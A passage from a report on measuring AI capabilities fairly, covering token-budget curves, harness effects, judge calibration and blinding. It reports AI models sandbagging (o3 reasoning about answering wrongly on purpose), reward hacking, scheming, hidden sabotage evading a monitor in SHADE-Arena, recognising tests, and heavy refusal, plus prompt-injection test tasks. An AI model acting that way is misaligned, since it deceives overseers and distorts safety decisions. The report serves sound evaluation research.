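Here $N$ is the number of attempts, $s_i$ is the credit that attempt $i$ finally earned, and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens it had used when it first earned that credit. The last term equals 1 if $\kappa_i$ is at most $t$, and 0 otherwise. On a pass-or-fail test, $S(t)$ is the share of attempts that succeeded within $t$ tokens. The curve never falls, because a success stays on the record. If the curve is still rising when the team stops the runs, some of the unfinished attempts would very likely have succeeded with more tokens, and the same setup would have scored higher than reported.

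To judge whether a curve has levelled off, the researchers measure its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

$$g = \frac{S(T) - S(T/2)}{\log_{10} 2}$$

where $T$ is the largest budget tested. If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million, $g$ is 3 divided by 0.301, or about 10 points for every tenfold increase in budget. They call growth weak when $g$ is below 1. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, all ten models they examined were still above that line at 50 million tokens.

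A flat curve doesn't show that the model has reached its limit either. The curve may be flat because the harness loses track of earlier work or cuts off long commands, in which case a better harness would raise it. A team can conclude only that more tokens in this setup probably wouldn't help.

The argument also depends on how the team scores the runs. Each attempt gets credit for its best submission, so the curve can't fall. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, scores were lower on most of the benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a larger budget can lower the score if only the last answer counts. Cheating can also push a score above the model's real ability. METR cut its estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6 after removing runs with reward hacking.

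In a safety decision, a larger budget won't change the conclusion if a valid score already exceeds the threshold. But a score that is below the threshold and still rising with the budget doesn't show that the model would stay below it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million.

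Even a low success rate can be dangerous if attempts are cheap. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. If a model succeeded in one such run out of 20, the cost per success (the total spent on all attempts divided by the number of successes) would be about $200 at the average price and under $1,200 at the highest. This cost falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Reporting it alongside the curve lets readers judge whether a particular attacker could afford the attack.

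### How much the harness can change the score

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the model stayed the same and the harness changed. On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of tasks in the standard harness of Scale AI, which built the benchmark, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. The 9.5-point gap is almost twice the 4.9 points that separated the six leading models in the standard harness.

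Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* confirms the lower score, reporting 45.89% with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Its runs allowed up to 250 turns and had no cap on cost. Sampling error of that size wouldn't produce a gap of 9.5 points. The higher score is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues took it from a leaderboard run by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. If the Claude Code runs had a different budget, that difference explains part of the gap.

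Scale's own leaderboard isn't fully standardised. Its top five entries ran in the mini-SWE-agent harness, while most of the models below them did not. Claude Opus 4.6 is among the five, with 51.9%, and Opus 4.5 ranks just below them, six points behind Opus 4.6. A reader can't tell how much of that gap comes from the newer model and how much from the harness.

A developer's own harness does not always give the best result. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code nor Codex seemed to outperform METR's default harnesses, at least in measuring the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. On Scale Labs' later DrugDiscoveryBench, a set of 82 tasks from early drug research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.7% in mini-SWE-agent and 65.4% in OpenAI's Codex, a difference that could be chance.

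METR's default harnesses are simple. In ReAct, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats, and Triframe is only slightly more complex. A simple harness can therefore be good enough for some tests, but on others the choice of harness matters far more. Zhang and colleagues also cite Holistic Agent Leaderboard results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini differed by nearly 48 points between a harness made for software repair and a general-purpose one. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues also found tentative evidence that harnesses built for one benchmark can outperform that same general-purpose harness.

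Papers often leave out model settings. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine and law. Of the full-text papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% reported whether that mode was on.

### Three ways to make elicitation fair

Developers may reasonably object if a comparison elicits better performance from their rivals' models than from their own. In a test of dangerous capabilities, they may object to the reverse, which would make their own models look more dangerous. An organiser could give every model the same harness or the same budget, or let each developer supply its best setup.

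The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* takes the shared-harness approach, running all models in Terminus-2, a plain command-line harness, rather than in developers' own. This removes one obvious source of unfairness but doesn't make the harness neutral. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness has no retries or checks, the improved one adds retries and compresses earlier context, and the full one also has the model check its work and can return to an earlier state. The scores are in per cent.

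| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |

A different model ranks first in each harness, so the organiser's choice of harness would have decided the winner. Some leads are tiny. Kimi K2.6 leads in the improved harness by one attempt in 200, which another round of runs could easily reverse. The full harness beat the minimal one by 8.5 to 13 points for every model, so the grid is much better evidence that the harness changes scores than of which model suits which harness.

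A shared harness is a more serious problem when it comes from one of the competitors. OpenAI suggests its open-source Codex CLI as a possible shared harness for coding agents. It also asks outside testers to use Codex as a "common floor" for OpenAI's own models, which is reasonable because many users run them that way. The case for using Codex with other developers' models is weaker, because OpenAI can train its own models on Codex's tools and message formats, while rivals' models may never have been exposed to them. Zhang and colleagues cite a harness that LangChain, an agent-software company, tuned around one model and that produced a lower score with another.

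Independent harnesses can favour a model by accident. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long run as the context fills up. A harness without compaction would lower the scores of models that use it well and make little difference to the rest.

An organiser can look for such favouritism by running every model in several harnesses, including those of the competing developers. Epoch AI has moved in this direction by adding Claude Code and Codex in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. If the organiser then reports each model's best result, it has to choose the harness on tuning tasks and try the same number of harnesses for every model. Otherwise the best-of-20 problem returns, and the model with the most tries gains the most from luck.

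An equal budget is hard to define. imec's *Does your harness* compared harnesses on 64 tasks and found that the model GLM-5.3-Flash wrote about 2.1 million output tokens in Codex and almost 4 million in Claude Code, with about the same accuracy. A token limit that is ample in one harness could therefore constrain the model in another. A dollar limit is closer to what an attacker would care about, but prices change, and the cost of running an open model depends on the hardware.

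The size of the token budget also matters. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, and that its measured trend in cyber capability over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Giving every model the same low limit therefore hides more of what the newest ones can do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over a wide range of matched budgets, which at least shows whether the ranking depends on the limit the organiser chooses.

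Having testers put equal effort into each model has a similar flaw. Twenty hours of tuning will achieve more on a model the team knows well, or on one whose developer has supplied a guide, as OpenAI does for its models. The organiser could require every developer to provide the same kind of guide, but it can't make the guides equally good.

Letting each developer use its best setup comes closest to measuring what each model can do. But if one developer has worked on its harness for a year and another for a week, part of the gap between their scores reflects that difference, and OpenAI advises labelling such results as comparisons between systems. Developers' incentives also vary by test. A developer wants the highest score it can get on a commercial coding benchmark, but a high score on a test for dangerous capabilities may delay a release, so it has a reason to stop tuning early. METR's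 check with a second team helps, because if outsiders can easily beat the developer's score, the developer's setup wasn't the best available.

None of the three is enough alone, but an organiser can run each model both in a shared setup and in the strongest setup anyone has found for it, with the same tasks and scoring. The shared setup should be used to rank models, and the strongest one to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. If extra safeguards were required at 50%, and a model scored 45% in the shared setup and 60% in its strongest one, relying on the shared result alone would mean the model didn't get those safeguards.

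## Calibrating evaluators, and how that differs from eliciting capabilities

A team can find the strongest setup for a model and still report the wrong score if its parser or judge makes mistakes in grading the model's work. Calibrating an evaluator means measuring its errors against a reference with known or agreed answers, and correcting them where possible. Suppose a model succeeded in 50 of 100 transcripts but a judge credits it with 60. The team can calibrate the judge to learn how many real successes it missed and how many failures it counted as successes.

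"Calibration" also commonly refers to stated confidence, whereas evaluator calibration concerns the verdicts that go into the score. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Researchers apply the same test to judges that state how confident they are. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), for example, examines whether a correction to a judge's stated confidence still works when the task changes. A judge can do well on this test and still produce a useless score. If 70% of the transcripts are successes and the judge gives every transcript a 70% chance of success, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a team that counts anything above 50% as a success will report a score of 100%.

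### Three kinds of reference

The usual reference is a random sample of transcripts graded by experts. They decide which attempts succeeded, and the team compares their decisions with the judge's. The experts don't have to be infallible. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper on when an agent should keep changes it has made to itself, accepts any reference procedure that the team fixes in advance, such as a deterministic check or a human protocol with a way of settling disputes. The calibration then holds only relative to that procedure. In the invented cyber task, a program can compare the submitted flag with the real one, so people only need to check whether the model obtained it legitimately.

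To compare scorers across teams, an organiser can freeze a set of transcripts and send identical copies to every team. Because the model's behaviour is the same in every copy, any difference in the results comes from the scorers. Without labels, the comparison shows which scorers are more lenient than others but not which are right. If experts have labelled the transcripts, the same set can be used to calibrate every scorer. Fiedler points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) that a team that replaces its judge needs no new labels, because it can run the new judge on the old set. The organiser may want to include awkward cases, such as flags in the wrong format, but should keep them apart from the random sample so that they don't make the scorers' error rates look worse than they are on ordinary transcripts.

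Both of these references start from existing transcripts, so neither can show whether a team elicited the model badly. To detect poor elicitation, an organiser needs a reference model with a known capability that researchers built in. If the model can solve 60% of the tasks but a team reports 40%, the error could come from either the input setup or the scorer. If the team also scores a set of labelled transcripts correctly, the input setup is the likely cause.

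### Sensitivity, specificity and the correction

A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it marks as failures. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out how these two numbers determine the reported score:

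$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Here $p$ is the observed success rate, $\theta$ the true rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. The first term is the successes that the judge catches, and the second is the failures that it wrongly passes. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

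This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

In the following invented example, two teams test the same model on the same tasks. Team B elicits more capability from the model but uses a stricter judge.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 50% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.80 |
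| Judge's specificity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Real successes counted | 38% | 40% |
| Failures wrongly counted | 6% | 2.5% |
| Reported score | 44% | 42.5% |
| Corrected score | 40% | 50% |

Team B has the better elicitation but reports the lower score, 42.5% compared with team A's 44%. If a safety policy required extra safeguards at 45%, neither score would trigger them, although the model actually succeeded half the time in team B's setup. The correction recovers the true rates, which are (0.44 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 0.40 for team A and (0.425 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.50 for team B.

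When success is rare, as it may be on a test for a dangerous capability, specificity matters most. If the true success rate were 2%, team A's judge would measure 11.7%, and 84% of the successes it counted would be false. Having a person read every success the judge counts is then an easy safeguard, because there are few of them.

The correction is only as good as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected score:

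$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of test transcripts, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of labelled failures and successes. The quantity $q_0+q_1-1$, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. As $J$ approaches 0, the uncertainty grows without limit.

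Suppose each team has 500 independent test transcripts and labels 100 successes and 100 failures. Team A's corrected score is then 40% ± 7 points and team B's is 50% ± 8, at 95% confidence. The difference is 10 ± 11 points, so the teams could not be confident that B's elicitation was better. Doubling the labels would narrow the margin on the difference to about 9 points.

People could get a margin of about 7 points for either team by grading 200 random transcripts without a judge. A judge is therefore worth using only when there are far more transcripts than people can read, and even then it has to be accurate. Lee and colleagues calculated that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before a corrected judge can beat direct human grading with the same number of labels, however many transcripts it grades. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena,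 where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition for beating human grading. GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges.

### How calibration differs from elicitation

Both tasks change the score, and a team can easily do one while believing it is doing the other.

| | Elicitation | Evaluator calibration |
|---|---|---|
| What the team adjusts | Prompts, tools, harness and budget | The parser, rubric or judge, or a correction to the score |
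| What counts as success | The model completes more tasks, by a fixed scoring standard | Verdicts match the reference, whether the score rises or falls |
| Which way errors run | Mostly down, since poor elicitation hides ability | Up or down |
| What data it needs | Practice tasks and new runs of the model | Labelled transcripts, both successes and failures |
| When to stop | The remaining failures look real and a second team can't easily beat the score | The team knows the error rates precisely enough for the decision at hand |

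The UK team could have addressed its 2024 problem with flags in the wrong format through either elicitation or scoring. Rewriting the ambiguous prompt would have been elicitation, but the team corrected the scoring by marking the attempts correct by hand. Singapore's first GSM8K score in the 2024 pilot needed both an elicitation fix, to the length limit, and a scoring fix, to the parser.

Elicitation and calibration conflict most over when to stop. A team doing elicitation has good reason to keep going while the score rises. If it calibrates its judge the same way, it will fix the mistakes that lower the score and leave the ones that raise it. A developer hoping for a low score on a dangerous-capability test is tempted to do the opposite. To guard against both, a team should look for false successes as hard as for false failures, and measure the final error rates on labelled transcripts that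 it didn't use to improve the judge.

The order of calibration and prompt tuning also matters, because a team that tunes its prompts with an uncalibrated judge may select for the judge's mistakes. Suppose the model succeeds 40% of the time with a plain prompt, and team A's judge reports 44%. Another prompt makes the model finish each attempt with a confident summary. The true rate falls to 35%, but the summaries lead the judge to pass a larger share of failed attempts, and its specificity drops to 0.80. The judge now reports 46%, so the team picks the worse prompt. Calibrating before tuning would help catch this, and the team needs to calibrate again once it has frozen the setup, because tuning changes the transcripts. For the same reason, Lonkar requires a fresh calibration sample for every changed version of an agent, though he supports the rule with theory and a simulation rather than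 tests on real agents.

Calibration also can't make up for weak elicitation. Team A's corrected 40% accurately measures how the model performed in team A's setup, but it understates what the model can do by at least 10 points.

### Testing elicitation on models with a hidden capability

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability a team has failed to elicit. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding an ability. They trained a model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The model's score with the password shows how much ability there is to recover. A tester then tries to restore that performance without the password, and the share restored measures how well the elicitation method works.

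On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning (further training) on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, required a few hundred examples. When the demonstrations were often wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, adding more didn't recover the full performance. This is a problem when evaluating models more capable than the people writing the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, still often worked when testers could recognise good answers but not write them.

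*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the exercise adversarial. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One group at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic prepared five models, two of which had hidden abilities, and a second group had to work out which. Using prompts, transcripts and the models' internal activity, the second group classified only one of the five correctly. Once it could also train the models, it classified two correctly.

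The training worked much better for eliciting capabilities than that result suggests. One correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, while demonstrations from other tests did not help. The training was a poor lie detector because it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too. A jump in the score therefore shows that the earlier setup was too weak, but not that the model was hiding anything. That ambiguity is acceptable for a team that only wants to know what a model can do.

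Locked models are nearly useless for finding faults in a scorer. Suppose a model's true success rate is 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation. The tester has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden percentage points, or 75%. Team B's judge would report rates of 20%, 50% and 42.5%, which also give a recovery of 75%. The judge's errors cancel in this ratio as long as its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so the team would learn that its elicitation was fairly good but would learn nothing about its judge.

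Success on these models may also give testers too much confidence. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms because of its own goals or reasoning. Both of their sandbagging models also came from a single base model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds a version that should be harder to unlock, because it is trained so that its internal representations, as well as its answers, differ when the password is missing. Whoever prepares such a model has to keep the password from the testers, who could otherwise use it to unlock the hidden capabilities directly.

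### Judges and human annotators in the 2025 joint exercise

The network of government institutes compared judges with people in its 2025 exercise on AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a strand, led by Singapore, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The strand tested how safely agents behave rather than what they can do, but the judges still had to read long transcripts and give a verdict, as they would in a capability test.

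Singapore ran two agents with simulated tools on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or web page contained instructions to send private data to a stranger. Two judge models, one large and closed and the other smaller and open, marked each transcript as a pass (safe) or a fail, and so did human annotators from the participating institutes.

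In UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the larger judge disagreed with the annotators on about 23% of tasks on average, and the smaller one on about 28%. Depending on the language, the rates ranged from 15% to 36% for the larger judge and from 23% to 41% for the smaller one. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The smaller judge's developer says the model supports only English. According to the paper, judges cannot yet reliably replace people for this work.

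In most languages, the judges were more lenient than the annotators because the judges missed details. Some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question. Annotators failed these runs because the agent had already partly complied, while some judges passed them because the agent hadn't finished the task. The judges also misread tasks, and treated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In one case, a judge recognised that the agent had started the task but still recorded an outright refusal. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the annotators.

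Some of these errors look fixable. Under the original prompt, the judges had to decide whether each task was malicious before grading the agent's behaviour, even though the organisers already knew. France's institute wrote an alternative prompt without that step, which should at least prevent misreadings of the task.

A discrepancy rate alone isn't enough to correct a score. Annotators passed the larger agent on about 46% of tasks on average. A judge that disagreed on 23% of them could have reported any pass rate from 23% to 69%, depending on the direction of its errors. To use the correction, a team needs separate error rates for runs the annotators passed and runs they failed. A lenient judge makes an agent look safer in this exercise, but makes a model look more dangerous on a capability test, where a pass means the model completed the harmful task.

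### A blind calibration on 57 cases

The annotators in the joint exercise recorded their labels on a separate sheet from the judges' verdicts, but they could see the verdicts. If any of them looked, the true disagreement may have been higher than the recorded one. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) hid the automated verdicts from its reviewers. Fig is a system that builds text games to draw out behaviours such as deception and sabotage, then uses a judge to decide whether the model attempted them. The researchers wanted to know whether writing an evaluator for each game was worth the extra cost over using one general rubric for each behaviour.

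One reviewer labelled 59 cases from 37 games. Two turned out to have faulty setups, which left 57, with 28 attempts and 29 non-attempts.

| | General rubric | Game-specific evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the reviewer | 49 | 44 |
| Wrong verdict | 7 | 5 |
| No verdict | 1 | 8 |

The general rubric matched the reviewer in 86% of cases, and the special evaluators did in 77%. The special evaluators did worse only because they more often gave no answer. On the 49 cases that both answered, the special evaluators matched the reviewer 44 times and the general rubric did 43 times. The general rubric therefore looks better only if a team counts unanswered cases as errors instead of dropping them, so calibration results need to include the number of unanswered cases.

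Even this careful exercise is too small to support a precise correction. The general rubric's seven errors could all be missed attempts, which would put its sensitivity at about 75%, or all false alarms, which would put its specificity at about 76%. The two cases would need corrections in opposite directions.

### When human graders disagree

A second reviewer independently labelled 20 of the Fig cases and agreed with the first on 17 of them, or 85%. The judge's 86% agreement therefore appears no worse than a second person's, although with only 20 cases the true rate of agreement between reviewers could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%. Reviewers agreed much less often on a vaguer question, whether an opponent in the game had played realistically. In the first batch, two reviewers agreed on 13 of the 23 episodes where both gave a clear answer, which is little better than chance. Annotators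 in the joint exercise also disagreed on cases such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without anonymising it.

A judge's error rate may not have a clear meaning if the people defining the errors disagree. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the graders agree or have already resolved their disagreements. If they haven't, their mistakes end up in the correction. Suppose a judge is perfect, the true success rate is 40%, and the graders get 10% of successes and 10% of failures wrong. If half of the calibration sample are true successes, the judge appears to have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and the formula changes its accurate 40% to 37.5%. If the sample instead has the same 40% success rate as the test, the formula gives 42%, which is also wrong but has a clear meaning, because it is the score the graders themselves would have produced.

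Disagreement between graders limits how precise a calibrated score can be, but a team can often reduce it. When a program can check the outcome, as with a flag, the team should use that check instead of a grader's opinion. For other outcomes, it can decide in advance how to treat predictable borderline cases, such as partial compliance, have two people grade each transcript independently, and send their disagreements to a third. Gu and colleagues used a third grader this way for the question about realistic opponents. A team should still publish how often the first two graders agreed, because the final label doesn't show how close the decision was. If competent graders still disagree on a case after all this, the rubric probably doesn't define success well enough, which a better judge won't fix.

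### When a judge's errors differ between models

The correction assumes that a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on the test transcripts as on the calibration sample. This may not hold if the transcripts and the sample come from different models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges checked on one model's outputs perform worse on other models' outputs because the models write differently. Judges may also favour models from their own provider.

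Fiedler's experiment shows how much damage this can do. He had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer multiple-choice questions, removed the final letter from each response and asked a judge whether the reasoning led to the right answer. He used the answer key as ground truth. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a sensitivity of 0.988 for Qwen's responses but only 0.746 for Gemma's. The table gives each model's estimated accuracy in per cent. The differences come from repeated resampling of the data, so they may not match the other columns exactly.

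| Biology questions | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6 | 71.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw score | 69.9 | 82.6 | −12.7 |
| Both corrected with Qwen's error rates | 24.4 | 57.7 | −33.0 |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 57.5 | 57.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ | 80.7 | 65.8 | +14.9 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and sharing one calibration made the error much larger. Using separate error rates removed the false lead, but the 95% interval for the difference, −63.5 to +52.8 points, was too wide to show which model was better. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead. It starts with the success rate in a human-labelled sample of the model's own responses, then adjusts that rate according to how the judge's scores on the full test differ from its scores on the sample. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, so a bad judge does little harm. PPI++'s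 interval of +5.9 to +23.7 points still did not contain the true difference.

This was a hard case, in which the judge's $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The error from sharing a calibration grows in proportion to $1/J$, so it is smaller with a good judge. Suppose team A's judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 on one model and 0.85 on another, with a specificity of 0.90 on both. If the second model's true rate is 40%, correcting its score with the first model's error rates gives 35%. That 5-point error is tolerable for some purposes, but large enough to reverse a close ranking or move a score across a threshold.

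A shared correction can distort a comparison even when a check finds no significant difference in the judge's quality between models. On Fiedler's maths questions, the check found no such difference and the two models were almost tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Labelling a sample from every model in every input setup is safer. With three models, three setups and 200 labels for each combination, this takes 1,800 labels. A shared set of frozen transcripts would need only 600 and would serve any number of judges, but the error rates might not carry over to transcripts from each team's own harness.

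Judges can also give inconsistent verdicts on the same transcript. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, had judges rank ten candidate answers through a commercial provider, then sent the same requests the next day. Agreement was 0.78, below the 0.99 they had required in advance. A follow-up found nearly the same agreement for repeats on the same day (0.805) and the next day (0.800), so the delay was not the cause. The candidates were very nearly tied, so yes-or-no verdicts on clearer cases should vary less. A team can measure this noise by running its judge several times on the labelled transcripts. Because a provider may also change the model behind an unchanged name, the team should rerun those transcripts with each new batch of tests and recalculate the error rates if the verdicts have shifted by more than the noise.

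## What blinding can hide, and from whom

Calibration can reveal that a judge is more lenient towards some models than others. Blinding is meant to prevent some of that bias by hiding information, such as which model produced an answer, from someone whose judgment it could sway. Four parties in an evaluation might know something that biases the result, and hiding information from one of them does little about the others.

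| Who lacks the information | What they don't know | Bias it guards against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders, human or AI | Which model produced a transcript | Favouring a model because of its name or maker | Writing style, typical refusals, or a model that names itself |
| Analysts | Which model each label in the data stands for | Choosing exclusions or statistics that suit a preferred model | Familiar scores, refusal rates or running costs |
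| Developers | The tasks and how the team scores them | Adjusting a model to suit the test | The developer's own servers receive the tasks |
| The model under test | That it is taking a test | Behaving differently than in real use | Artificial tasks, or file names that mention a test |

Analysts get the least attention of the four, although their choices can matter a great deal. For example, METR's three rules for counting cheating gave very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, and an analyst who knows whose model it is might find reasons to prefer one rule. To prevent this, a colleague can replace the model names with codes, and the analyst can choose every rule before learning what the codes mean. This works poorly if the analyst recognizes a coded model's score from a press release.

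### Hiding the test from the model

Frontier models can often recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which such models distinguished evaluation transcripts from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

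The evidence on how much recognition changes behaviour is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert actions, and adding such reasoning reduced them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Knecht's group used open-weight models, so both results could be right. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

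A test of dangerous capabilities can rarely be disguised. The prompt in the invented cyber task is a request for a flag, which few real users would make. A model's recognition that it is being tested does the most harm in such tests if the model has a reason to score low. In one OpenAI test, the prompt led OpenAI's o3 to believe that a high score would cause it to lose abilities, and o3 reasoned about getting some answers wrong on purpose. Training the model on correct demonstrations is probably a better defence than a more realistic prompt, since it restored the hidden abilities in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging experiment.

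### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their alignment evaluations on each other's models. Both companies covered the same six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They accessed each other's models through the public API that outside programmers use, and each relaxed some external safety filters that would have interfered with the tests.

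Most of the tests measured behaviour, such as whether a model would help with a crime or deceive its user, rather than dangerous capability. One exception was SHADE-Arena, in which an agent has to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing.

Anthropic found that, overall, o3 was as well aligned as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with clearly harmful requests, and every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree. On SHADE-Arena, the Claude models were much better at hidden sabotage. Anthropic attributed most of that gap to its own software, which didn't preserve the models' private reasoning from one turn to the next.

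OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at following an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. On tests of factual accuracy without web access, the Claude models refused up to 70% of questions and so made few false statements. o3 and o4-mini answered far more questions and got more of them wrong. Across 13 scenarios designed to elicit scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least often.

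Both teams knew whose models they were testing. The only blinding was in Anthropic's scoring, where the judge, Claude Opus 4, didn't see which model it was grading unless the model named itself. Opus 4 still graded its own conversations alongside a competitor's. o3's good result suggests any favouritism was limited, but without a second judge nobody can tell whether o3 should have been further ahead.

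OpenAI's jailbreak test shows that a grader can score models unequally without favouring any developer. The automated grader often marked a refusal as a failure if the model redirected the request instead of bluntly declining, which happened more often to the Claude models. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the errors and concluded that most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's two reasoning models came from the grader. Their correction is more credible because it helped a competitor. It also required people to read the answers closely, and hiding the models' names would not have replaced that work.

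Neither company intended a precise comparison, and the numbers can't support one. OpenAI's staff had developed almost all the scheming scenarios against OpenAI's own smaller reasoning models, and had found the prompts for the test of conflicting instructions by attacking particular models. The Claude models therefore faced attacks aimed at other models' weaknesses. Anthropic ran many of its tests in a harness that was built for Claude and passed tool commands as plain text. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with that format in about 6% of transcripts.

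Anthropic, for example, grouped o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as more cooperative with misuse, while OpenAI found it strongly resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic had used system prompts that encouraged the model to comply, and OpenAI had disguised harmful requests, such as by rephrasing them as questions about the past. Both findings could be correct. Blind grading would not have resolved the difference, because the teams asked the model to do different things.

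### A medical study with judges from four providers

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, measured what happens when a model grades its own answers. He deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations from HealthBench. A careful model should notice that something is missing, express uncertainty, or ask a question. He counted a confident, definitive answer as over-commitment.

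Four models answered all 50 conversations. GPT-5.5 first judged the 200 saved answers, and then all four models judged them. The table gives the over-commitment rate in per cent, where lower is better.

| Model | GPT-5.5 as the only judge | Average of the three judges from other providers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14 | 30 |
| Grok 4.3 | 16 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28 | 33 |

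GPT-5.5 came second when it judged itself and third, close to last, when the other providers' models judged it. Its original lead over Grok was only two points, or one answer in 50, so a small change could have reversed the order. The 16-point rise in its own rate is more striking.

Part of that rise comes from general leniency. GPT-5.5 approved 84% of all the answers, while the other three judges approved 72% to 81%. Excluding each model's own provider also means that a different set of three judges scores each model, so the scores in the right-hand column aren't on a single scale. After adjusting for leniency, Afrasyab still found that GPT-5.5 gave its own answers about 11 points more than the other judges did.

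He then checked whether chance could explain the pattern across all four providers. There are 24 ways to pair four judges with four models, and the real pairing produced the strongest association, which gives a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04. The effect for GPT-5.5 alone was not statistically significant. Dropping any single judge from the full panel left the ranking unchanged, so the unreliable arrangement was using GPT-5.5 as the sole judge of a comparison that included itself.

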